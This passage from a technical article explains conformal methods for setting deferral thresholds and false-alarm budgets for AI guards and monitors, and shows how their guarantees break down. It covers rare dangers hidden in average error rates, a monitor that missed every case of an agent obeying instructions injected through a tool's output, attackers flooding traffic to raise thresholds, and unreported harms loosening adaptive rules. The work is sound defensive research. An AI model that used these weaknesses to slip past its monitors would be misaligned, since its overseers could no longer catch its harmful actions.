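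The result bounds the *expected* loss, averaged over possible calibration sets. *Learn then Test* instead guarantees that the chosen threshold meets the target with probability at least 1 − δ. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) draws the same contrast. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels that a medical image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

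Selective risk does not meet the method's conditions, because it can rise as the assistant becomes more cautious. If an assistant gives ten answers and one is wrong, its selective risk is 10%. If a stricter threshold then removes five of the correct answers, the risk rises to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to this case by adding an allowance to the error bound. The allowance depends on how far the chosen threshold moves in the ranking of calibration examples when one of them is removed. With 1,000 examples, a 10% target and an average largest move of five places, it is about 0.9 percentage points. The allowance should be small when confidence ranks answers reasonably well.

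### The minimum share a system must defer

Better statistics cannot rescue a model that makes too many mistakes. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any method must defer. Let μ be the base risk, meaning the error rate if the system answered everything, and let *a* be the share it defers. The error rate among the answered cases may be at most α, and among the deferred ones it cannot exceed 1. Therefore

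μ ≤ α(1 − *a*) + *a*, which rearranges to *a* ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

If the system's base error rate is 24% and the target is 10% among the cases it answers, it must defer at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of cases. Deferring 14% would not be enough, because even if all 14 deferred cases in every 100 were errors, the remaining 10 errors among 86 answers would make a rate of 11.6%.

A system can reach this minimum deferral rate only if every case it defers is a complete failure. If its confidence score is unrelated to correctness, deferring more cases does not change the expected error rate among those it handles, so it can meet the target only by deferring every case.

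### Why most of Kotte's configurations failed

Kotte tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. The tasks were finding names in text, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting structured data. Combining these with up to six confidence scores and four targets from 5% to 20% gave 716 configurations. Kotte calls the method conformal risk control, but the procedure is fixed-sequence testing of selective risk, with δ = 0.1.

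Kotte compared three ways of testing each threshold. The first was Hoeffding's bound, in a slightly wider version that uses 2/δ instead of 1/δ. The second was the empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when the losses vary little. In the third, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each graded answer that the error rate is below the target. If the true rate is at or above the target, the gambler cannot expect to gain and has at most a 10% chance of reaching $10. The test accepts a threshold if the gambler finishes with at least $10.

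| Test | Certified, of 716 | Of the 88 with low variance | Of the 628 with high variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 72 | 8 |

The guarantees held when the calibration and test data came from the same dataset. No certified configuration exceeded its target in the main test. Over five splits of the data, only one configuration exceeded its target, and it did so in only one split.

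Most configurations could not be certified because the models made too many errors. The average base risk was 46% for finding names, 62% for factual questions and 42% for multiple choice, so meeting a 10% target required deferring at least 40%, 58% and 36% of cases respectively. Extracting structured data had a base risk of about 3%, and Kotte could often certify it without deferral. At a 40% target, the best test certified 28% of the configurations for finding names, but only 13% for factual questions.

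High base risk does not fully explain the failures to certify. The largest model had a base risk of 24% when finding names in news articles, so it could in principle have met a 10% target by deferring 15.6% of cases, but no combination of score and test certified it at that target. Kotte had only two scores for this model, both based on the probabilities it gave to its own words. Averaged across models, these scores had AUROCs of about 0.54 on this dataset for telling good outputs from bad ones, barely better than chance. Kotte could certify the model at a target of 25%, but that is above its base risk. Agreement among repeated answers was a better score on most datasets, with AUROCs of up to 0.82.

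### Stopping part-way through an answer

A reasoning model can also defer before it finishes. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to read a language model's internal state after each token (a word or part of one) and estimate the chance that the final answer will be correct. The model stops when that chance falls below the value of the fallback. For example, if handing a problem to a person is worth 30% as much as a correct answer, the model should stop once its chance of success drops below 30%.

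This rule provably does at least as well as never stopping. It also does at least as well as deciding at one fixed point, provided that attempts that look hopeless don't recover before that point. Both proofs assume that the model's estimate of its chance of success is exact.

The estimates helped in practice. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the model Phi-3 answered 16% correctly without deferral. When it deferred on 90% of problems, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, against 34% for the baseline methods. By Kotte's formula, the model would have needed to defer on only 75% of problems to reach the same accuracy with a perfect deferral score.

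Davidov and colleagues choose the threshold from the value of the fallback, so their method does not guarantee any particular error rate. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) does control the rate of wrong early answers. It uses one threshold to stop when the model has probably found the answer and another to stop when the model will probably never find it.

A model that checks its uncertainty 50 times has 50 chances to stop by accident. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) accounts for this by setting the stopping threshold from the highest uncertainty reached in each calibration attempt. At most a chosen share of similar new attempts will then cross the threshold at any point. This limits how often the model stops but does not limit the error rate among the answers it finishes.

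### How an average hides a rare danger

A system can meet a guarantee on its average error rate without catching any dangerous cases. Suppose an assistant answers nearly every request and makes mistakes on 4% of the ordinary ones. One request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the assistant handles all of these wrongly. Its overall error rate is 0.999 × 4% + 0.1%, or 4.096%. The dangerous requests add only about 0.1 percentage points, so a 5% guarantee still holds. If the assistant deferred half of the ordinary requests and none of the dangerous ones, the dangerous requests would add about 0.2 points.

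This calculation assumes that graders count a harmful answer as an error. If they check only whether the answer is correct, working attack code counts as a success and lowers the measured error rate.

A strict enough target would protect against a rare danger. If a share π of requests is dangerous and coverage is *c*, a selective risk of at most α implies a miss rate of at most α*c*/π, as long as every dangerous request the system handles counts as an error. For the assistant, with *c* close to 1, a 5% target gives a meaningless limit of 5,000%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% would require a 0.01% target. Certifying that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 graded answers without an error of any kind, so an assistant that gets 4% of ordinary requests wrong would not qualify.

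Larger groups can have the same problem. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single threshold let the error rate exceed its target in up to 47% of trials when they changed the mix of easy and hard questions. They propose separate thresholds for nested groups, such as a subject and the levels of difficulty within it, and divide δ among the groups so that all the guarantees hold at once. On a set of science questions with a 10% target, this reduced the share of trials over the target from 11% to zero for Qwen3-4B, but coverage fell from 85% to 48%.

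This method gives rare groups little protection. Salem and colleagues drop any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples, because even a perfect record on so few cases cannot establish a low error rate. The system then applies the threshold of the larger group that contains them. If a sample of 2,000 requests contained two dangerous ones, the dangerous requests would be covered only by the guarantee on the average error rate, which does not protect them.

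### Severity weights and separate budgets

Developers could make rare dangers count for more by weighting each error by the harm it does. *Revelation Control* (2026) proves that limiting how often errors occur does not limit expected harm unless one also limits or assumes something about their severity. *CHOIR* (2026) applies conformal risk control to predicting injuries in road crashes, with weights from an official American scale of crash costs. It bounds the expected cost of cases in which the model's set of predictions leaves out the true severity. For fatal injuries, the guarantee limits the share of *all* crashes that are both fatal and missed, and it assumes that the records do not under-report deaths. If fatal crashes are rare enough, the model can miss most of them and still meet a low limit.

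Weights also increase the amount of data required. Suppose the developers of the earlier assistant, with its possible loss of $100,000 and review cost of $5, want the expected loss per request to be at most $5. In the formula for conformal risk control, *B* is now $100,000. With 10,000 calibration requests and no harm in any of them, the left side is still about $10, so the assistant must defer every request. The developers need at least 19,999 calibration requests before the assistant can handle any requests itself.

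The calibration requests must come from real traffic, with any dangerous ones still included and correctly labelled. If the developers removed the dangerous requests first, the formula would give the same answer, but the guarantee would not apply because the calibration requests would no longer be exchangeable with future ones. Giving a loss a weight of $100,000 has no effect if that loss never appears in the data.

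The other remedy is to set a separate error limit for each class of harm, and an agent could have one for each kind of tool call. *Learn then Test* allows several limits at once by accepting a setting only if it passes a separate test for each. In one example, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited both the share of familiar CIFAR-10 images that a system rejected as unfamiliar and the error rate of its predictions on the rest. Both limits applied to familiar images because the calibration data contained no others. The system also rejected more than 99% of the unfamiliar ImageNet images in one test set, but the method didn't guarantee that rate.

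To limit the share of dangerous requests that the assistant misses, developers need dangerous requests to test it on. Showing with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold misses at most 10% of them takes 29 independent examples, and a limit of 1% takes 299. In both cases, the assistant must catch every example. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, finding that many means reading roughly 29,000 or 299,000 requests. The guarantee covers only dangerous requests drawn from the same distribution as the examples, so it doesn't extend to kinds of danger that nobody anticipated.

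## Setting a false-alarm budget with conformal methods

Conformal methods guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate rather than just estimate it. Developers can use a sample of benign cases to set a threshold so that the AI defers, on average, on at most a chosen share of future benign cases. This guarantee holds for any score they use. The proof uses the same idea as conformal risk control.

### From a score to a p-value

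Suppose a guard has scored *n* benign requests that played no part in its training. When a new request *x* arrives with score *s*(*x*), the guard computes its *conformal p-value*:

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of benign scores at least as high as *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1).

If three of 199 benign scores are at least as high as a new request's score, the request's p-value is 4/200, or 2%. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, the guard defers on every request whose p-value is 5% or less.

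A p-value only shows where a request's score ranks among those of ordinary requests. A p-value of 2% doesn't mean the request has a 2% chance of being harmless, because that chance depends on how often dangerous requests arrive and how they score, and the formula uses neither.

Developers can use one p-value to choose among several actions. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes an email filter that sends a message to an analyst if its p-value is at most 10%, sends it to a specialist at 1%, and blocks it at 0.5%. Each threshold limits the share of legitimate emails that get that action or a stricter one.

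### Why the average false-alarm rate stays within the budget

The guard ranks the new request together with the *n* benign ones, from the highest score to the lowest. If the new request is benign and exchangeable with the others, and no two scores are equal, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks. Its p-value is its rank divided by *n* + 1. The guard defers when the p-value is at most the budget α, which happens exactly when the rank is at most *k*, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. Under those conditions, the chance of deferring on a benign request is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most α.

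Tied scores cannot break the guarantee. The formula counts every benign score equal to the new one as if it were higher, which gives the new request the least suspicious rank among the tied scores. This can only raise the p-value, so it can only reduce false alarms.

The developers can set the threshold at the *k*th-highest benign score and have the AI defer on any request that scores above it, instead of computing a p-value for each request. With 199 benign scores and a 5% budget, *k* is 10.

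Adding 1 to the sample size matters most in small samples. With 20 benign scores and a 5% false-alarm budget, the conformal threshold is the highest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.8% on average. Without the added 1, a developer might choose the second-highest score, because only one of the 20 exceeds it, but a new benign request has a 2/21 chance of exceeding it, or 9.5%.

The proof also requires developers to choose the scoring function before they calibrate and leave it unchanged. If they had trained the guard on the same 199 requests, it would probably give those requests lower suspicion scores than new benign ones, and the threshold would be too low. Bista and colleagues recommend collecting and scoring a fresh benign sample after any change to the model.

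### The rate for the sample actually drawn

Like the limit in conformal risk control, the 5% limit holds on average over possible calibration samples, so the false-alarm rate may exceed 5% with the sample that developers draw. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, call this average guarantee *marginal* and a guarantee for the sample in hand *calibration-conditional*.

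We can see how much luck matters by labeling each benign request with the share of all future benign requests that would score higher. If scores never tie, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for a randomly drawn benign request. The false-alarm rate at the tenth-highest of 199 scores is therefore the tenth-smallest of 199 random numbers between 0 and 1. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives this explanation, and the result goes back at least to *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012).

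In general, the realised false-alarm rate follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution, with mean *m* = *k*/(*n* + 1) and standard deviation √(*m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* + 2)). For 199 scores and a 5% budget, this is Beta(10, 190), which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

If 1,000 teams each drew their own 199 benign requests and followed this method correctly, about 460 would have a false-alarm rate above 5%, including about 65 with a rate above 7.5%. A team could not tell from its calibration data whether its own rate was above either level.

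### Aiming below the budget

A team that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% can aim for a lower average rate. If it uses the *r*th-highest score as its threshold, the true rate exceeds 5% only if fewer than *r* of the 199 calibration requests come from the most suspicious 5% of benign traffic. The team should expect about ten such requests. The chance of drawing four or fewer is 2.7%, and the chance of drawing five or fewer is 6.4%, so the loosest threshold that meets the 95% standard is the fifth-highest score, which has an average false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

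With more data, the assistant's developers leave less of their false-alarm budget unused. With 10,000 benign requests and a 1% budget, they would move the threshold from the 100th-highest score to the 84th-highest, for an average false-alarm rate of 0.84%.

This calculation assumes that the benign requests are independent draws from the traffic the guard will see, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. It also assumes that the developers choose the budget beforehand. To compare many thresholds and then pick one, they need a bound that holds for all of them at once. Bates and colleagues provide several such bounds. With 1,000 benign scores and 90% confidence, one of them raises a p-value of 2.5% to 3.8% and the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to about 0.46%.

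*Neyman–Pearson classification* leads to the same threshold. It limits one kind of error and then minimises the other. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, apply it to any classifier that produces a score. If the limited error is false alarms, their algorithm holds back some benign cases from training and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. It then chooses the smallest *j* for which

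Σ C(*n*, *i*) (1 − α)ⁱ αⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summing over *i* from *j* to *n*.

The left side is the chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds α when the threshold is the *j*th-lowest score. With 199 scores and both α and δ at 5%, *j* is 195, so the threshold is again the fifth-highest score.

Tong and colleagues also used 1,000 simulated datasets to test the common practice of choosing the lowest threshold with an observed false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The true rate exceeded 5% for about half of the datasets, and cross-validation (averaging the observed rate over five parts of the data) did not help.

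The two approaches use dangerous examples differently. Developers train a Neyman–Pearson classifier's score on both safe and dangerous examples, so they can aim to catch as many dangerous cases as possible within the false-alarm budget. If they have enough dangerous examples, they can instead limit misses and minimize false alarms. Tong and colleagues did this for forecasts of state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. For their best model, they suggested a 20% limit on missed onsets, with 90% confidence, if political scientists could accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%.

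### How small budgets exhaust the data

With *n* benign examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a guard with too few examples can never defer. A 0.1% budget needs at least 999. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest benign score. The average false-alarm rate is then 0.1%, but there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%.

Such a threshold is also fragile. If one of the 999 requests is in fact dangerous and scores above all the others, its score becomes the threshold. The guard will then handle every dangerous request that scores no higher.

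Even setting the threshold at the highest score gives 95% confidence of staying within the budget only if (1 − α)ⁿ is at most 5%. The table gives the smallest sample that meets each standard. The last column shows roughly how many benign cases are needed to bring the standard deviation of the realised false-alarm rate down to a tenth of the budget.

| False-alarm budget | Guarantee on average | Guarantee with 95% confidence | Standard deviation of a tenth of the budget |
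|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 1,000,000 |

Researchers sometimes use calibration samples close to these minimums. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, calibrates one of its 1% budgets on 200 prompts. The conformal threshold for 200 prompts is the second-highest score, and its true false-alarm rate has about a 9% chance of exceeding 2%, even if future prompts come from the same source.

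For agents, the number of independent examples can be much smaller than the number of scores. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies monitors that read a language model's internal activations while it works as an agent. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate at each step interrupts 40% of harmless ten-step tasks if the steps are independent. Developers can avoid this by calibrating on the highest score in each task, but each task then counts as only one example. In one experiment with a web-browsing agent, the calibration data contained only 23 independent groups of harmless tasks. A 10% budget at 95% confidence requires 29, so Gao could not set a threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms.

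### Testing many cases at once

A false-alarm budget limits the share of safe requests that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. If the assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, ten of them dangerous, a 1% budget allows about 100 false alarms. Even if the guard catches all ten dangerous requests, about 91% of the alarms are false. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counted as zero when there are no alarms.

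The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of *m* requests from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th-smallest p-value is at most α*k*/*m*, and flags the *k* requests with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 requests and a target α of 10%, the guard can flag a single request only if its p-value is at most 0.0001, but it can flag 20 if all their p-values are at most 0.002.

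All the p-values depend on the same benign sample, so they are not independent. If that sample happens to contain unusually low scores, every new request looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate within its target on average. Other tests are less robust, including Fisher's test, which combines the p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. When the batch is three times the size of a large benign sample, its nominal 5% false-alarm rate rises to 20.5% unless developers correct for the dependence.

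A shortage of benign data matters more when dangerous cases are rare. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 benign scores, a batch of 1,000 cases and a 10% target. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure must flag at least ten cases or none. If the batch contains ten anomalies and the score separates them perfectly from the benign cases, the procedure finds them all. If it contains only five, the procedure finds 3.1% of them on average, because it can flag them only when several benign cases have equally extreme p-values. With 1,999 benign scores, it would find all five.

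Protecting against an unlucky benign sample reduces detection more here than it does for a single threshold. In a simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach with samples of 1,000 benign scores, the standard procedure found 56% of anomalies on average, but its false discovery rate exceeded the 10% target for 31% of the samples. An adjustment for 90% confidence reduced that share to at most 2%, but the procedure then found only 0.1% of anomalies. With 5,000 benign scores, the adjusted procedure found 48%.

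The decision on a request also depends on the rest of its batch. In another simulation, the procedure flagged the same anomaly, with the same p-value, 75% of the time when it was batched with 24 benign cases but only 45% of the time when it was batched with 249. An assistant that must answer immediately has no complete batch. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, note that versions for cases arriving one at a time tend to flag fewer cases, since they must decide without seeing later p-values.

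### The same budget with opposite catch rates

None of these methods guarantees a catch rate, because benign data cannot determine one. A guard that never defers catches nothing, yet its false-alarm rate and false discovery rate are both zero.

In the invoice-paying example, genuine amounts follow a bell curve around $500. Suppose two developers calibrate the agent on the same 199 genuine invoices with a 5% budget. One uses the amount as the score, so large invoices look suspicious, and the other uses the negative of the amount, so small ones look suspicious. The first agent defers above the tenth-largest amount, typically about $582, and the second defers below the tenth-smallest, typically about $418. Both thresholds have an average false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, and both realised rates follow the same Beta(10, 190) distribution.

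If every fraudulent invoice is for $900, the first agent catches them all and the second catches none. If thieves send $20 invoices to test whether anyone is checking, the results are reversed.

Real detectors also differ widely under the same false-alarm budget. Bista and colleagues calibrated three language-model classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails with a 1% budget. All three stayed within it when tested on other emails from the same collection.

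| Classifier | False-alarm rate | Catch rate for phishing and spam |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for this task | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, not trained for it | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, not trained for it | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Part of GPT-4o's problem was that it gave only ten different scores, so many emails tied and the threshold could move only in large steps. A looser threshold caught 88.7% but had a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. Averaging three varied runs for each email produced 105 different scores, and the conformal threshold then caught 73.2% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

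A high AUROC is no protection either. One of Gao's monitors predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at a threshold set for a 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did obey. (Some of Gao's other thresholds exceeded their budgets on new tasks, a problem that a later section takes up.)

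Bista and colleagues advise developers to reject a classifier if it catches too few cases while staying within the false-alarm budget. For this reason, they rejected GPT-4o's original scores for a 1% budget after testing them on 4,080 phishing and spam emails.

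## What happens to the guarantees when inputs shift

The guarantees on selective risk and on false alarms hold only if future cases resemble the calibration sample. Real traffic changes when, for example, a product launches in a new country, a school term begins, or a company connects the assistant to a new tool. Statisticians have developed several corrections, each of which requires either some overlap between old and new cases or feedback on how past decisions turned out.

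Most of this work concerns prediction intervals, such as a range for tomorrow's electricity demand, but the results carry over to guards. An interval misses the true value when that value's score exceeds the threshold, so a method for making 90% intervals corresponds to a guard with a 10% false-alarm budget. (Papers on intervals use "coverage" for the share of intervals that contain the true value, which is different from coverage in selective prediction.)

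### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, consider changes in the mix of inputs that leave the relation between an input and its outcome the same. Their method, *weighted conformal prediction*, gives each calibration case a weight *w*(*x*), which is the probability of that input in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old. A case that has become twice as common counts twice. For a guard, the p-value of a new request becomes

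*p*(*x*) = (*w*(*x*) + total weight of benign requests scoring at least *s*(*x*)) / (*w*(*x*) + total weight of all benign requests).

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose a calibration sample has 900 conversational requests and 100 about code, and the guard tends to give code higher suspicion scores. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is 0.80, which flags 18 of the conversational requests (2%) and 32 of the coding requests (32%). If more programmers then start using the assistant and half of all requests are about code, the false-alarm rate rises to about 17%, the average of 2% and 32%.

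Conversational requests now have a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and coding requests 0.5/0.1, or 5. Suppose 9 conversational and 8 coding requests in the sample score at least 0.95. A new coding request with a score of 0.95 then has a p-value of (5 + 9 × 0.56 + 8 × 5)/(5 + 1,000), just under 5%. The guard therefore defers from about 0.95 upwards, and the false-alarm rate falls to about (1% + 8%)/2, or 4.5%. But the guard no longer defers on dangerous requests that score between 0.80 and 0.95.

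A few heavily weighted requests largely determine the new threshold, so it depends more on which requests happened to be sampled. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the squared total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 360 requests instead of 1,000.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Without weighting, their 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time when the test conditions matched calibration, but only 82.2% of the time after they changed the mix of conditions. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8%, though results varied more between splits. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift. Developers would usually have to estimate the weights from a large unlabelled sample of new traffic.

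Weighting also works when classes become more or less common but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains. This could help when a known danger becomes more frequent, but only if the calibration data contain examples of it.

### Inputs that calibration never contained

If the assistant starts receiving requests to operate a web browser and the old traffic contained none, the weight for those requests is a positive number divided by zero. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every kind of input in the new traffic could also have occurred in the old.

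The method has trouble even with inputs that were merely rare. The new request's own weight *w* appears in both the numerator and denominator of its p-value, so with 1,000 calibration requests the p-value is always at least about *w*/(*w* + 1,000). With a 5% limit on false alarms, the guard can never defer on a kind of request that has become 53 times as common, whatever its score. The same problem gives a forecaster an infinitely wide interval, which is useless but safe, whereas a guard lets the system handle the unfamiliar request without help. Developers who want the system to defer on unfamiliar inputs must add a separate rule, and the guarantee doesn't cover that rule's false alarms.

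Estimating weights from live traffic also gives attackers some influence over the threshold. In the example, they could send thousands of harmless coding requests to increase the weight of coding requests, which would raise the threshold.

When inputs shift, a guarantee for the particular calibration sample drawn is harder to preserve than one that holds on average across samples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small region of inputs becomes about 21 times as common and the rest hardly changes. Bounds that scale with the largest weight are then as loose as if the calibration sample were 21 times smaller, so 10,000 requests would count as fewer than 500.

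For language models, the probability of a whole prompt is hard to estimate. One workaround is to give more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new one, which can make prediction sets more reliable on multiple-choice questions from unfamiliar subjects. This still requires some calibration prompts that are similar in relevant ways. The calibration prompts closest to a politely worded request for attack code may be harmless programming questions, whose scores are a poor guide to how the guard scores attacks.

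### Certify or refuse

A method can also check whether the available data support a guarantee on the new traffic, and give none if they don't. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who wants the system to answer at least a given share of new questions, with an error rate among those answers no higher than a given limit. Their method either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements or returns no threshold. It requires labelled examples from the old traffic, unlabelled examples from the new traffic and a known upper limit on the weights.

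They prove that if developers know only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify every attainable pair of targets, however much data it has. The practical version of their method therefore also assumes that developers can divide inputs into groups beforehand and that the shift changes only how common each group is.

Liu and colleagues checked the method in 1,024 simulated settings. With the true weights, it certified 583 settings with no violations of its targets. With estimated weights, it certified only 8, again with no violations. A simpler method that used the estimated weights without a formal guarantee clearly violated the targets in 662 settings. Weighted conformal prediction did so in 40, though it was not designed to meet both targets. Halving the distance between the targets and the limit of what was possible roughly quadrupled the labelled data required.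 The method issued no certificate in a test that moved a question-answering system from SQuAD, a set of questions on Wikipedia articles, to questions on news stories.

After a refusal, developers know not to rely on the old threshold. But a certificate cannot cover an entirely new kind of danger, because an upper limit on the weights excludes inputs that never occurred in the old traffic.

### How much an unknown shift can cost

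Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the damage from a shift without requiring developers to know its form. Developers choose a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, usually giving recent cases more. In terms of a guard, the average false-alarm rate then exceeds its budget by at most

Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / (1 + Σ *w*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if calibration case *i* and the new case swap places. The measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the cases are independent, *d*ᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two cases.

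Suppose the distribution drifts by 0.0001 with each case, so that the oldest of 1,000 calibration cases is 0.1 away from the new one. With equal weights, the bound allows the false-alarm rate to exceed its budget by 10 percentage points. If each case instead has 1% less weight than the one after it, the allowed excess falls to about 2 points. But the weights then total only 99, so the smallest possible p-value is 1%, and a guard with a budget below 1% can never defer.

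Barber and colleagues tried fixed weights on records of electricity use in Australia. Over a long stretch of the data, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value far less than 90% of the time, while the weighted intervals stayed close to 90%. Fixed weights also preserve the guarantee if nothing has shifted, whereas the method of Tibshirani and colleagues loses its guarantee if developers weight for a shift that did not happen.

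The bound gives little protection to a small new subgroup. If one request in 1,000 comes from a new group and the rest are as before, the distance between the old and new traffic is at most 0.001. The overall false-alarm rate can then exceed its budget by at most about 0.2 percentage points, even if the guard defers on every harmless request from the new group. But the distance between the old traffic and the new group alone may be 1, in which case the bound allows almost any false-alarm rate for that group.

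If the new group is dangerous, the bound doesn't limit how many of its requests the guard misses. When dangerous requests score exactly like benign ones, the distance is zero, even though the guard can't tell the two apart by score.

### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use feedback instead of weights. Their method raises or lowers its error budget after every prediction:

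αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the working budget at step *t*, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working budget by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The working budget cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is infinitely wide and cannot miss, and above 1 it is empty and cannot hit. Adding up all the updates therefore shows that the average error rate after *T* steps differs from α by at most

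(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ).

The limit on the gap between the average error rate and its target holds for any sequence of data. If the working budget starts at 10%, the limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. Its error rate over two-year windows stayed within the range that chance alone would produce, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed budget failed.

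*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) refines the earlier rule to give bounds for shorter periods without requiring developers to know how large the shift is. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that shrinking the steps suitably preserves the long-run average and lets the threshold settle if the data are stable. But smaller steps also slow the threshold's response to a new danger.

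A long-run average is weak protection when a single error can be irreversible. Suppose an agent uses the same update to decide how readily it acts, counting each harmful action as an error. With a target and starting budget of 1% and a step size of 0.005, the same argument allows up to 103 harmful actions in the first 10,000 tasks. Deleting a customer's only backup would count as one of them, and 99 harmless tasks would restore the agent's earlier willingness to act. After 19,800 tasks without harm, the agent would stop deferring altogether, leaving it with no protection against a new danger.

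### The feedback problem

Gibbs and Candès observe the outcome at every step because a stock's volatility can be measured whatever the forecast was. Deferring systems often get less feedback. If a question-answering system defers a question, perhaps nobody checks what its own answer would have been, so the system gets feedback only on the questions it answered.

Reviewers judge the requests a guard defers, but often no one looks at those it lets through until somebody reports harm. A person who has obtained working attack code has no reason to report it. If the system counts unreported outcomes as successes, the adaptive rule loosens the threshold after every undetected failure. If people report only one harmful outcome in ten, holding the reported rate at 1% allows a true rate of 10%.

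Kotte proves that a system that sees outcomes only for the cases it handles cannot guarantee that its observed error rate will stay below the target at every moment, unless it defers on everything. An adversary can make the first handled case an error, which puts the rate at 100%. Kotte attributes this to the missing feedback, but the same argument works against a system that also learns the outcomes of deferred cases, since earlier outcomes don't reveal the next one. Full feedback does allow a limit on the average risk so far among all cases above a given confidence level, whether or not the system handled them.

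### Sixteen transfers to new datasets

Kotte tested language models on different datasets from the ones used to calibrate them. Models that find names in text were calibrated on news articles and tested on social-media posts or Wikipedia. Models that answer questions were calibrated on trivia and tested on questions people had typed into Google. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the cases each model handled. The table also gives the smallest share of cases that any method would have to defer to meet that target, calculated with the formula for minimum abstention.

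| Transfer | Error rate without deferral | Minimum deferral | Fixed threshold missed target | Adaptive threshold missed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News to social media | 40–53% | 33–48% | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| News to Wikipedia | 43–63% | 37–59% | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Trivia to Google questions | 75–84% | 72–82% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The adaptive method missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. With either method, the few runs that met the target deferred on all or nearly all cases.

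These results are weaker evidence against adaptive thresholds than they appear, because the update that Kotte prints moves the threshold in the wrong direction. The system answers when its confidence is at least λ, but an error lowers λ, so the system answers more readily after a mistake. The results are consistent with this, since on social-media posts the smallest model answered 99% of cases with an error rate of 53%, while the largest deferred on every case.

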